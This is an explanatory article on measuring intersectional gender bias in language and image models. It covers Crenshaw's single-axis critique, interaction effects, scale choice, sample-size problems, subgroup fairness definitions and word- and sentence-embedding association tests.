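# Intersectional gender bias in language and vision models: how race, class and dialect change it

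## How gender bias can depend on race, class and dialect

Language models and image models learn from large collections of text and pictures, and many of them treat women and men differently. A model may link nursing to women and engineering to men, recognise men's faces more reliably than women's, or score a job application lower when it has a woman's name on it. Research often finds that the size of the gap between women and men, and sometimes its direction, depends on a person's race, class, skin tone, dialect or accent.

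This research builds on intersectionality, the view that one cannot infer the disadvantage of Black women, for example, from separate studies of sexism and racism. *Stereotyping, prejudice, and discrimination at the intersection of race and gender*, a psychology review by Hudson, Myer and Berney (2024), traces the idea to Black feminist writing of the 1960s. It has since reached AI policy. Ulnicane (2024) examined four prominent reports on intersectionality in AI, which typically used voice assistants, humanoid robots and hiring tools as examples. Ulnicane warned that policymakers might treat such reports as women's and minorities' issues and leave the main agenda unchanged.

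Most later work starts from a legal argument. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw objected to what she called the single-axis framework, the habit of looking at race and sex one at a time. She argued that this habit leads people to see the typical victim of racism as a Black man and the typical victim of sexism as a white woman, and that Black women therefore get protection only so far as their experience matches one or the other.

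Her best-known example is a lawsuit against General Motors. Before 1970, the company's assembly plant in St. Louis employed women in the "cushion room," which made car seats and upholstery, but the only Black woman at the plant was a janitor. The plant hired 154 Black women for production work between 1970 and 1973, nearly all of them in 1973. When a recession came in January 1974, the company laid workers off by seniority, starting with the most recently hired. The plant lost about a quarter of its 8,561 workers, including every Black woman except the janitor.

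Five of the women sued General Motors on behalf of Black women as a group, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against them in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). According to Crenshaw, the court considered sex and race separately. It saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It thought the race claim belonged with another race case already pending against the company. The women could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both".

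Accounts of the case often stop at the lower court's ruling, which makes it look like more settled law than it was. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld part of the result and reversed part, and the judges said they did not entirely share the lower court's reasoning. The seniority claim failed because the Supreme Court had recently ruled that a neutral seniority system stays lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. Crenshaw notes that other courts did hold that the Act protects Black women. The case is useful mainly as a clear example of a reasoning mistake that is basically statistical.

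### Main effect, simple effect and interaction

The court found that the company hired women. But a statistic for "women" mostly describes the largest group of women, and at this plant before 1970 those were white women. Similarly, a statistic for "Black employees" mostly describes Black men if most of the Black employees are men. Both statistics can show no sign of discrimination while the company turns away nearly every Black woman who applies.

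Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that two firms receive the same 1,400 applications and hire the following share of each group.

| Group | Applicants | Hired by firm A | Hired by firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 450 | 30% | 30% |
| White women | 450 | 30% | 20% |
| Black men | 450 | 30% | 20% |
| Black women | 50 | 10% | 10% |

An auditor who looks only at gender finds that firm A hired 28% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants. An auditor who looks only at race finds that it hired 28% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants. Neither would raise an alarm over a gap of two percentage points, yet the firm hired Black women at a third of the rate of everyone else.

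Three terms from statistics describe what the auditors missed. A *simple effect* is the effect of one attribute within a single group. At firm A, the simple effect of gender is zero among white applicants, while among Black applicants women do 20 points worse than men. The *interaction* is the difference between those two gaps, here 20 points. Starting from race gives the same result, because Black women do 20 points worse than white women, while Black men do as well as white men. The *main effect* of gender is the average of its simple effects, here 10 points, although no applicant at firm A faces a 10-point penalty for being a woman. The auditor's two-point gap is smaller than the main effect because it gives every applicant equal weight, and few applicants are Black women.

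Firm B also hires 10% of Black women, but its hiring rate is 10 points lower for women than for men of the same race, and 10 points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants of the same gender. The interaction is zero because Black women face both biases but no additional penalty for the combination. Researchers therefore can't distinguish firm A from firm B if they know only that Black women had the lowest hiring rate. They need the rates for all four groups so they can compare the gaps.

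Interactions can also reverse the direction of an effect. If a firm preferred men among white applicants and women among Black applicants by the same margin, the two simple effects would cancel out, and the main effect of gender would be zero even though gender affected decisions in both groups.

Firm B can count as an intersectional case as well as firm A. Crenshaw wrote that Black women sometimes meet the discrimination that white women meet, sometimes the kind that Black men meet, often both at once, and sometimes discrimination aimed at them specifically as Black women, "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Only the last of these needs an interaction. Firm B is an example of both at once, which she calls double discrimination. Hudson and colleagues complain that psychologists have sometimes reduced intersectionality to an interaction term in a regression, leaving out the history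 and power relations that the idea was meant to bring in. That complaint seems right about the theory as a whole. But to decide whether a model's gender bias depends on race, the interaction is the quantity to look for, and an additive result like firm B's is a real finding of a different kind.

Looking at Black women alone can leave too few people to show discrimination, as Crenshaw illustrates with *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held at least 70% of the company's first-level supervisory posts and Black women never held more than 2.2%. The court would not let Moore, a Black woman, represent all women, so she could not use the figures for women as a whole and had to rely on those for a handful of Black women. The court observed that two more promotions would have brought the number of Black women up to the expected level, and it declined to find discrimination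 on so little evidence. AI researchers also have too little data, because the group in question is usually the smallest of the four.

### Three hypotheses about who fares worst

Social psychologists have proposed several accounts of how race and gender combine, and three of them make predictions that tests of AI models can help assess.

*Double jeopardy* is the simplest hypothesis. It holds that people with two disadvantaged identities fare worst because they belong to two low-status groups. *Perceived Discrimination in the Context of Multiple Group Memberships*, a study of how much discrimination people expect to face, describes its prediction that women of colour will expect more than men of colour, white women or white men. The study also describes a rival, the ethnic-prominence hypothesis, which predicts that ethnic-minority women and men will expect about the same amount because both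 think mainly of their ethnicity. Double jeopardy predicts only a ranking, and Firms A and B both fit it, so evidence for double jeopardy does not by itself show an interaction.

Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach proposed the idea of *intersectional invisibility* in 2008. They argued that people picture a typical Black person as a man and a typical woman as white, so they overlook Black women, who fit neither image. Hudson and colleagues describe memory experiments in which participants had to recall who had said what, and made more mistakes about people who were atypical of their race and gender. In another study, people's stereotypes of "women" matched their stereotypes of white women, and their stereotypes of "Black people" matched those of Black men, but their stereotypes of Black women tended not to resemble those of either "women" or "Black people".

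Being overlooked is not always harmful. Some evidence in the review suggests that Black women leaders are penalised less for aggressive behaviour than Black men or white women are, though people still doubt their intelligence and ability to lead. The hypothesis therefore makes no firm prediction about hiring rates. It does predict that Black women will be missing from descriptions of Black people and of women, and that observers will misremember or misidentify them.

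It also does not necessarily apply to other minorities. People in the United States seem to picture the typical Asian person as a woman, and Asian men, rather than Asian women, show the signs of invisibility. Hudson and colleagues connect this to work on "gendered race", which finds that Americans associate Blackness with masculinity and Asianness with femininity. A result about Black women is therefore a poor guide to Asian women, and "women of colour" may be too broad a category to test.

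The *subordinate male target hypothesis* holds instead that men of a disadvantaged race, not women, receive the harshest direct discrimination. It grew out of Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto's social dominance theory. A later version, the theory of gendered prejudice, adds the evolutionary argument that men compete with men of other groups for status and resources, so hostility between groups falls mostly on men. Hudson and colleagues list a fair amount of support for the hypothesis. In a laboratory task where participants decide quickly whether to shoot the person on a screen, white participants were biased towards shooting Black men but not Black women. In an audit of employers, Arab applicants of both sexes received fewer callbacks than white ones, and three extra years of experience narrowed the gap for Arab women but widened it for Arab men. Hudson and colleagues also note that researchers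 have mostly tested the hypothesis in male-dominated settings, where one would expect a larger racial gap among men anyway.

Unlike double jeopardy, this hypothesis is by definition about an interaction. In *Damned if she does*, Buhl, Asbrock and colleagues (2024) state it as the claim that the link between belonging to a subordinate ethnic group and suffering racist discrimination is stronger for men than for women. Firm A contradicts it because its whole racial gap is among women. A third firm could satisfy both hypotheses. If it hired 50% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women, the racial gap would be 30 points among men and 10 among women, as the male target hypothesis requires, and Black women would still have the lowest hiring rate, as double jeopardy requires. Which hypothesis a result supports can therefore depend on whether the researcher compares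 gaps or ranks groups.

The way employers combine gender and ethnicity may also depend on the occupation and the minority group. *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* (2020), a hiring experiment in five European labour markets, raises this possibility and compares double jeopardy with the male target hypothesis.

These theories are about people. A language model has no motive to defend its status or fear rivals, so output that matches one of these patterns is evidence of the pattern but not of the motive. The model may have learned the pattern from text written by people who had such motives. It may equally have seen too few examples of one group, which would produce something very like invisibility without any psychological cause.

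### What studies measure, and how a model learns who someone is

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three outcomes. One is *stereotyped content*, which is what a model associates with a group or writes about it, such as the jobs and character traits it gives a Black woman in a story. Another is *unequal accuracy*, where a system makes more mistakes for some people than for others, as when speech recognition mishears one accent more often or software misjudges the gender of a photographed face. A third is *unequal decisions*, where a model ranks, scores or recommends equally qualified people differently. A model can show one of these biases without the others. One that writes clichés about poor women might still score their job applications fairly, and a system with no stereotypes in the ordinary sense can fail on kinds of faces that were rare in its training data. Invisibility is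 mostly a prediction about content and accuracy, while the male target hypothesis is mostly about decisions, so different kinds of findings can support both hypotheses without contradiction.

The systems also differ, though most turn their input into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a word, sentence or image. Things that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so researchers can measure how close "woman" is to "nurse". Older word embeddings such as GloVe give each word one fixed list. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* that this is awkward for intersectional questions, because "Black woman" is two words and adding "rich" or "poor" to "woman" changes its meaning. A *sentence encoder* can represent the full phrase because it turns a whole sentence or document into one embedding. A *language model* of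 the kind behind chatbots produces text, one piece at a time, so it can also give advice or make a decision. Image models include classifiers, which label pictures; generators, which make pictures from written descriptions; and image-text encoders, which place pictures and captions in a shared space of embeddings.

These systems get information about a person's identity only through a *cue*, meaning anything that indicates identity, and the choice of cue affects what a study can find. The most direct cue is a stated label, such as "a Black woman". A name is less direct but can suggest gender and race together, which makes it convenient for hiring experiments. However, Charlesworth and colleagues point out that names do not encode sexual orientation, religion, body weight, age or disability.

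Dialect can suggest a person's race even when they don't state it. This research mainly studies African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans, and compares it with Standard American English (SAE), the socially favoured variety. A sentence written in AAE may suggest that its author is Black, but it usually reveals little about the author's gender, so an experiment that changes only the dialect can reveal a racial bias but not how that bias interacts with gender. A recorded voice often conveys both accent and gender, and a photographed face often conveys both skin tone and gender, though skin tone is only a rough stand-in for race.

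A cue can clearly signal two identities without both affecting the response. Hudson and colleagues describe a "lens" theory of human perception in which an observer may see a Latina as a woman in one setting, as a Latino person in another, and only sometimes as both. If something similar is true of models, the same model could show an interaction between gender and ethnicity when the prompt is about childcare but not when it is about a loan.

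## What a sound intersectional measurement requires

The hiring example compared the gender gap among Black applicants with the gender gap among white applicants. The same subtraction works for any outcome that researchers can average, such as an error rate or a score:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men)

Each label in the formula stands for that group's average. Statisticians call the result a difference of differences. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to pairs of attributes, such as race and gender, to test whether models tailor their answers to the combination. Llama had five significant interactions, three of them between race and gender. Qwen3-14B had six, all between race and age, and Phi-4 had one. The paper concludes that interactions are "real but sparse and model-specific", so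 a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

Many audits never do the subtraction. They report an intersectional harm when a combined group fares worse than each of its attributes alone, a rule that *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) calls the single-attribute criterion. This rule would flag Firm B, which hired 19% of women, 19% of Black applicants and 10% of Black women, even though its two biases simply added up. *LLM GerryMandering* instead measures how far a group's actual average lies from the average predicted if each attribute had only its separate effect. Its significance test removes only the interaction between attributes and keeps their separate effects, since a test that removed both would show only that identity matters in some way.

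### Percentage points or ratios

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 1% of words wrong for white men, 5% for white women, 5% for Black men and 25% for Black women. The gender gap is 4 percentage points among white speakers and 20 among Black speakers, so the interaction is 16 points. On a ratio scale, however, there is no interaction, because the error rate for women is five times the rate for men in both racial groups.

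Both calculations are correct, but they assume different error rates for Black women when there is no interaction. The expected rate is 9% if the effects of race and gender add, and 25%, the observed rate, if they multiply. Ratios also change when the researcher counts successes instead of errors. White women's accuracy is 96% of white men's (95% against 99%), while Black women's is only 79% of Black men's (75% against 95%), so the ratios now show an interaction.

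Whether the gender gap is larger among Black or white speakers can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If error rates were 1% for white men, 4% for white women, 10% for Black men and 20% for Black women, the gap would be larger among Black speakers in points (10 versus 3) but smaller as a ratio (2 versus 4). Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds, which behave much like ratios when rates are low. As Uri Simonsohn discussed in 2017 on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the sign of an interaction in such a regression may therefore not match the sign of its effect on the outcome.

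Firm B therefore shows no interaction in percentage points but does show one in ratios, because it hired white women at two-thirds the rate of white men and Black women at half the rate of Black men. Firm A's interaction remains on any scale that preserves the order of the rates, because it hired white women and white men at the same rate but Black women at a lower rate than Black men. An interaction also remains on any such scale if the gender gap changes direction between races. If the gap only changes size, the interaction can depend on the scale, so the reader needs to know which one was used.

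Percentage-point differences are usually better than ratios for measuring how many people a system harms. In the first example, the recogniser makes 200 more errors per 1,000 words for Black women than for Black men, and 40 more for white women than for white men. Ratios fit some legal standards better. Either measure is defensible if the researcher chose it before seeing the results, and reporting the error rates for all four groups lets readers check both.

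### Why interactions need so much data

An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect of the same size. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives the reasoning. Suppose a study collects N scores, a quarter of them from each of four groups, and that scores within a group have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount by which chance throws it off. The main effect of gender compares the average of N/2 women with the average of N/2 men:

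standard error of the main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages, each from only N/4 people:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times the data. To estimate the interaction with the same precision relative to its size, a study needs four times the sample if the interaction is as large as the main effect, sixteen times if it is half as large, and no extra data if it is twice as large.

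The half-size case assumes that an effect is fairly stable across groups, such as 25 points in one and 15 in the other. The post defends this as a reasonable default for psychology and medicine, but it may not hold for language models. If it does, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such a study does find a significant interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too big. A striking interaction from a small study is therefore likely to be exaggerated even when it is real.

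Unequal group sizes increase the uncertainty further. Firm A's 20-point interaction has a standard error of about 5.7 points, which would fall to about 4.5 if the same number of applications were divided equally among the four groups. The sample of only 50 Black women accounts for more than half of the uncertainty, and adding a thousand white men would barely reduce it.

Regression tables can also mislead. If the analyst codes white men as the reference group, the coefficient labelled "female" is the simple effect of gender among white people, not the main effect. At firm A that coefficient would be zero, and a careless reader might conclude that gender made no difference.

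Researchers who test language models can avoid some of these problems because they write the inputs themselves. They can make the groups equal in size, and they can send the same résumé four times with different names, so that differences between résumés don't affect the comparison. To generalise, a study needs many different prompts and names, because running one prompt a thousand times only gives a more precise measurement for that prompt. Recorded voices and photographed faces come from real people, so researchers can't enlarge a small group as easily.

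### Gaps that appear by chance

Audits often summarise unfairness as the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. The measured gap grows as auditors divide people into more groups, even when the system treats everyone alike. Suppose a system makes mistakes on exactly 10% of people in every group, and an auditor tests 1,600 people.

| Number of groups | People in each group | Typical gap between best and worst |
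|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 1 point |
| 4 | 400 | 3 points |
| 16 | 100 | 10 to 11 points |
| 64 | 25 | 26 points |

Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% for every group. With 100 people in a group, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of sixteen such estimates typically lie about three and a half standard errors apart. An auditor who split the same 1,600 people into sixteen equal groups instead of two would see the gap grow roughly ninefold and might wrongly conclude that intersectional analysis had uncovered hidden bias.

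Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward error affects common fairness measures, including some in widely available software. One of these measures, the variance between groups, has a simple correction. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), a set of slides on the same problem, gives it as the observed variance minus the average squared standard error, with negative results set to zero. For the sixteen groups above, the observed variance would be about 9 and the average squared standard error is 9, so the corrected estimate is close to the true value of zero. According to the slides, uncorrected measures cannot fairly compare one way of grouping people with another, since the error depends on the grouping. Lum and colleagues also warn that a small measured gap does not guarantee that a system is fair.

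Running many tests creates the same difficulty. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening by thirteen chatbot versions, reports race-by-gender interactions for two of them, both versions of Gemini, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.029. Even if no interaction existed, thirteen independent tests at the usual 0.05 level would have about a 49% chance of producing at least one significant result. The simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.004, which neither result meets. The paper calls these analyses exploratory, which is the right way to read them. The personalization study mentioned earlier corrected for multiple tests, which makes its twelve interactions more believable.

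The number of possible groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reaches 2,592 groups from a modest European list: three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. It proposes judging a system by one end of a confidence interval instead of a single estimate. If a system is right for 80% of a group of 25 people, the interval runs from about 67% to 93%. Someone who presumes the system fair until proven otherwise would use the upper end, while a pessimist would use the lower. Using the lower end gives a company a reason to test more people. Using the upper end can reward a company for not testing more, although in the paper's experiments that figure mostly rose as data were added.

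Recent statistical methods account for this uncertainty. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, attaches confidence intervals to every result and changes its method for some measures when a group has 50 members or fewer. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to test very small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) applies the idea to training by making the penalty for treating a group differently depend on how strong the evidence is. It also cites work in which uncertainty reversed the fairness ranking of models.

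Even a precisely measured gap between the best- and worst-scoring groups leaves out every group in between. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, point out that scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 produce the same gap as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. They also trained models to predict income from US census data and measured the share of high earners each model identified. One fairness method cut the largest gap between groups from 13.9 points to 2.8, but the group with the fewest high earners still ranked, on average, below the group with the most. If an employer, a lender and a landlord all used such models, the same people would be slightly disadvantaged each time.

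### Searching every subgroup

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, asked what it would take to rule out unfairness in all subgroups at once. In their example, a population is evenly divided by race and gender, and a classifier accepts all Black men and all white women but nobody else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so checking race and gender separately shows no disparity. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study which found that, on real data, common fairness methods often satisfy the fairness constraint for each attribute but violate it for combinations of attributes.

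Kearns and colleagues define *subgroup fairness* over a large collection of groups. A classifier satisfies it if, for every group in the collection,

(group's share of the population) × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. They give a similar definition for false positives.

Checking four groups is easy, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair subgroup is essentially the same task as finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone better than guessing. If the classifier treats a sizeable group differently, membership in that group helps to predict its decisions, and a rule that beats guessing points to a group that the classifier treats differently. Computer scientists already had strong evidence that no efficient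 method can always find such a rule, even when the rules are as simple as "Black and female and over 60". That limit concerns the worst case, but on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, the team used ordinary regression in place of a perfect search and was able to find unfair subgroups and train fairer classifiers. Failing to find a violation this way does not prove that none exists.

The weighting by population share is more controversial. Kearns and colleagues included it because nobody can reliably estimate how a system treats a tiny group, but it also makes mistreating such a group count for little. Firm A hired 29% of all applicants and 10% of Black women, who made up 3.6% of applicants. Multiplying the 19-point gap by that share gives about 0.007, so the firm would pass with a tolerance of 0.01. Himmelreich and colleagues observe that at this tolerance any group below 1% of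 the population has essentially no protection, because a classifier could be wrong about every member and right about everyone else and still pass. The definition also penalises gathering more data on a small group, since a 70-point shortfall counts as 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the sample and as 0.14 when it makes up 20%.

The objection seems right, because multiplying the gap by group size combines how badly a system treats a group with how confidently an auditor can measure that treatment. Reporting the gap with an interval around it keeps the two separate.

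### Comparing every pair of groups

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, drop the weighting and compare ratios. A system is *differentially fair* at level ε if, for every outcome y and every pair of groups s and t,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | s) / P(y | t) ≤ e^ε

Here P(y | s) is the probability of outcome y for a member of group s, and e is about 2.718. If all groups have the same chances, ε is zero. The definition extends the 80% rule, a guideline in US employment law under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the favoured group's is evidence of adverse impact. That ratio corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

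Under this definition, a system that is fair at level ε for every combination of race and gender is at least that fair for gender alone and for race alone. This is because the rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that went into it, so the gap between women and men cannot exceed the largest gap between the smaller groups. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions data, where ε is 1.51 for gender and race together, but only 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race. A system can be fair for gender alone and for race alone without being as fair for their combinations, which is why single-attribute audits miss so much.

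The 1.51 comes from the rejection rates. The university admits 93% of the most favoured group and 69% of the least favoured, a ratio of about 1.35, but it rejects the least favoured group four and a half times as often. Because the definition covers every outcome, an auditor cannot improve the score by reporting only the smaller admission ratio.

Differential fairness still cannot identify an interaction. Firms A and B both hired 30% of their most favoured group and 10% of Black women, so each has an ε of about 1.10. The measure shows whether any group fares much worse than another, but not whether the combination of race and gender added to the disparity. It also depends on the most extreme groups, and chance variation widens the measured gap between them. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) criticizes other comparisons of the highest and lowest groups for the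 same reason.

*Multicalibration* applies to systems that output probabilities. A lender's model is calibrated if 70% of the people to whom it assigns a 70% chance of repayment do repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require this to hold approximately within every group in a large collection, so that the model cannot be right about women on average by overrating white women and underrating Black women. They show that one can build such a predictor without making it much more complex, provided that the groups are large. Multicalibration requires calibrated predictions, not equal outcomes. Foulds and colleagues consider this requirement too weak where past discrimination has shaped the outcomes, since a model could accurately predict, and so perpetuate, the results of unfair treatment.

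### Borrowing information for small groups

*Partial pooling* offers a compromise between trusting a tiny sample and ignoring it. A multilevel model, the statistical model that does this, combines each group's own result with a prediction based on the other groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains that the model pulls estimates from sparse or noisy data further towards what the groups share. In the simplest case,

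weight on the group's own result = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the group's result and τ is the typical distance between a group's true value and its prediction.

Suppose a system's measured error rate for Black women is 22%, while the separate effects of race and gender predict 14%. If the measured rate has a standard error s of 6 points, and true rates depart from the additive prediction with a standard deviation τ of 3 points, partial pooling gives the measured rate a weight of 0.2 and produces an estimate of 15.6%. With sixteen times as many Black women in the sample, s falls to 1.5, the weight rises to 0.8, and the estimate becomes 20.4%. Survey researchers have long used a version of this method to estimate opinion in small regions. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) calls it the default for estimates below the national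 level and notes that the data determine how much to pool. That works when there are many groups, but a two-by-two study provides only one departure from the additive prediction for estimating τ, so the amount of pooling depends mostly on what the analyst assumes.

However, pooling towards an additive prediction shrinks the interaction effects that intersectional researchers are looking for. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tested related methods on simulated school assessments in which some states had only about two Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander students. Strong pooling gave more trustworthy intervals but increased the error of the estimates when the small group differed from the groups it borrowed from.

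Wang and colleagues suggest a way to check whether it is safe to borrow data from other groups. Using census data, they trained models on one group at a time, tested them on Black women, and scored the predictions on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For predicting income, the choice of training group made little difference. For predicting long commutes, models trained on Black women scored 67, against 64 for Black men, 63 for white women and 59 for white men. Even the best mixture of data on Black men and white women could not quite replace data on Black women, though they call the results somewhat noisy. For predicting public health insurance, such a mixture did about as well as data on Black women. Whether data on people who share their race or gender could replace data on Black women therefore depended on the task, even within the same census.

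### What counting subgroups leaves out

Some scholars object to the whole approach. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian et al., 2023) reviewed 30 papers on intersectionality and AI fairness and found that most reduced intersectionality to equalising a metric across subgroups. Nearly all (97%) dealt with the complexity of multiple identities, but only 53% discussed power. Those that did usually described the power of the AI system, not that of the people who choose its purpose and data. A single annotator may have coded as many as 19 of the papers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is large.

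A table of error rates does not show how often a system is used on each group. If the police in two cities bought face recognition software with identical error rates, and one force used it mostly in Black neighbourhoods, Black residents there would suffer more of the errors. Wang and colleagues make a related point about the metrics themselves. Swapping the labels "Black female" and "white male" would leave the usual scores unchanged, so the scores don't show which group fares worst. They recommend using knowledge of history and context to choose which groups to compare, instead of automatically comparing the highest-scoring group with the lowest.

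Measurement is still indispensable. Without figures for Black women, nobody can show that a system fails them, and Crenshaw's own account of General Motors relied on counts of who was hired and laid off. Ovalle and colleagues say that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright", and Wang and colleagues describe their technical steps as necessary but not sufficient. The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. The critics are right that measuring a gap between subgroups does not explain why it exists, and that an interaction of zero does not show that a system is just.

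### A checklist for reading the studies

- Does the study give results for all four groups, and not only for Black women?
- Did the researchers test the difference between the gaps? Data Colada describes a common mistake, which is to infer an interaction because one gap is statistically significant and the other is not. A 10-point gap with a standard error of 4 is significant and a 10-point gap with a standard error of 8 is not, but the gaps are the same.
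- Is the interaction in points, ratios or odds, and would it survive a change of scale?
- How many independent observations come from the smallest group? Repeated runs of one prompt do not count as new evidence, and in question benchmarks, as *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, indeterminate answers limit what subgroup metrics can show.
- How many groups, models and outcomes did the researchers compare, and did they correct for that?
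- Would another version of the test agree? Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, treats a model's bias as something that researchers cannot observe directly, so a measure of it has to prove itself. It should give similar results on repetition and with equivalent wording, and it should agree with other measures of the same bias.
- Does the outcome matter to anyone outside the test? A large interaction in word associations may have no counterpart in the decisions that a model makes about people.

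## Association tests on word and sentence encoders

An association test measures whether, in a model's embeddings, one group's names lie closer to certain words than another group's names do. The idea comes from psychology's Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than when the pairings are swapped. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of which ideas people associate.

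In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses distances between embeddings in place of people's reaction times. They applied it to GloVe, whose embeddings come from counts of which words occur together in web text. In a 1998 experiment, people paired flowers with pleasant words more easily than insects, with an effect size of 1.35, and European American names more easily than African American names, with an effect size of 1.17. GloVe's effect sizes were 1.50 and 1.41, respectively. The human and GloVe figures are not comparable, because the human ones depend on how much people differ from one another and GloVe's depend on how much the words differ.

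### How the test works

WEAT needs four lists of words. Two *target* lists, X and Y, represent the groups, such as white women's names and Black women's names. Two *attribute* lists, A and B, hold opposite qualities, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The test measures the closeness of two embeddings by their cosine similarity:

cos(w, a) = (w · a) / (|w| × |a|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Each name then gets an association score, which is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B. Here are invented scores for six names.

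| Name | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claire | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Molly | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Imani | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Keisha | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Latoya | 0.19 | 0.27 | −0.08 |

The effect size, d, compares the averages of the two groups:

d = (average score in X − average score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

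The white names average 0.06 and the Black names −0.02, a difference of 0.08. The six scores have a standard deviation of about 0.063, so the effect size d is about 1.3. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The maximum possible d is 2.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the difference. It divides the same six names into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. This happens twice, in the real division and in the one that swaps Molly with Imani. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so even a "large" effect can be unconvincing when the lists are short.

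The effect size d measures how cleanly the attribute words separate the two lists of names. It does not measure how far apart the groups are in absolute terms, or how strongly a model would favour one group over the other. If all six scores were a tenth as large, d would be the same.

### From words to sentences

WEAT works only on single words. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended it to sentences as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put each word into templates meant to add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here", and ran the same calculation on the sentence embeddings.

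Their main intersectional test, on the "angry Black woman" stereotype, compared 15 names common among white women with 15 common among Black women. One attribute list had 18 adjectives from writing about the stereotype, such as "loud", "hostile" and "domineering", and the other had rough opposites, such as "quiet", "friendly" and "submissive". A positive effect means the Black women's names lie closer to the stereotype.

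May and colleagues also tested a *double bind* that psychologists had found in experiments on people. Women who clearly succeed in a job associated with men seem less likable than equally successful men, and women whose success is uncertain seem less competent. They represented uncertain success with "Amy is an engineer" and clear success with "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills", and used men's names for comparison. As a control, they repeated the tests in neutral templates that did not mention engineering. In the last two columns below, a positive effect links men with competence and women with incompetence.

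| Encoder | Flowers and insects, sentences | Angry Black woman, names alone | Angry Black woman, sentences | Competence, neutral sentences | Competence, engineer sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the sentence | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| InferSent | 1.65 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| GenSen | 1.22 | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
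| ELMo | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.52 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT | 0.81 | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 0.62 | −0.32 | −0.17 | 0.39 | 1.17 |

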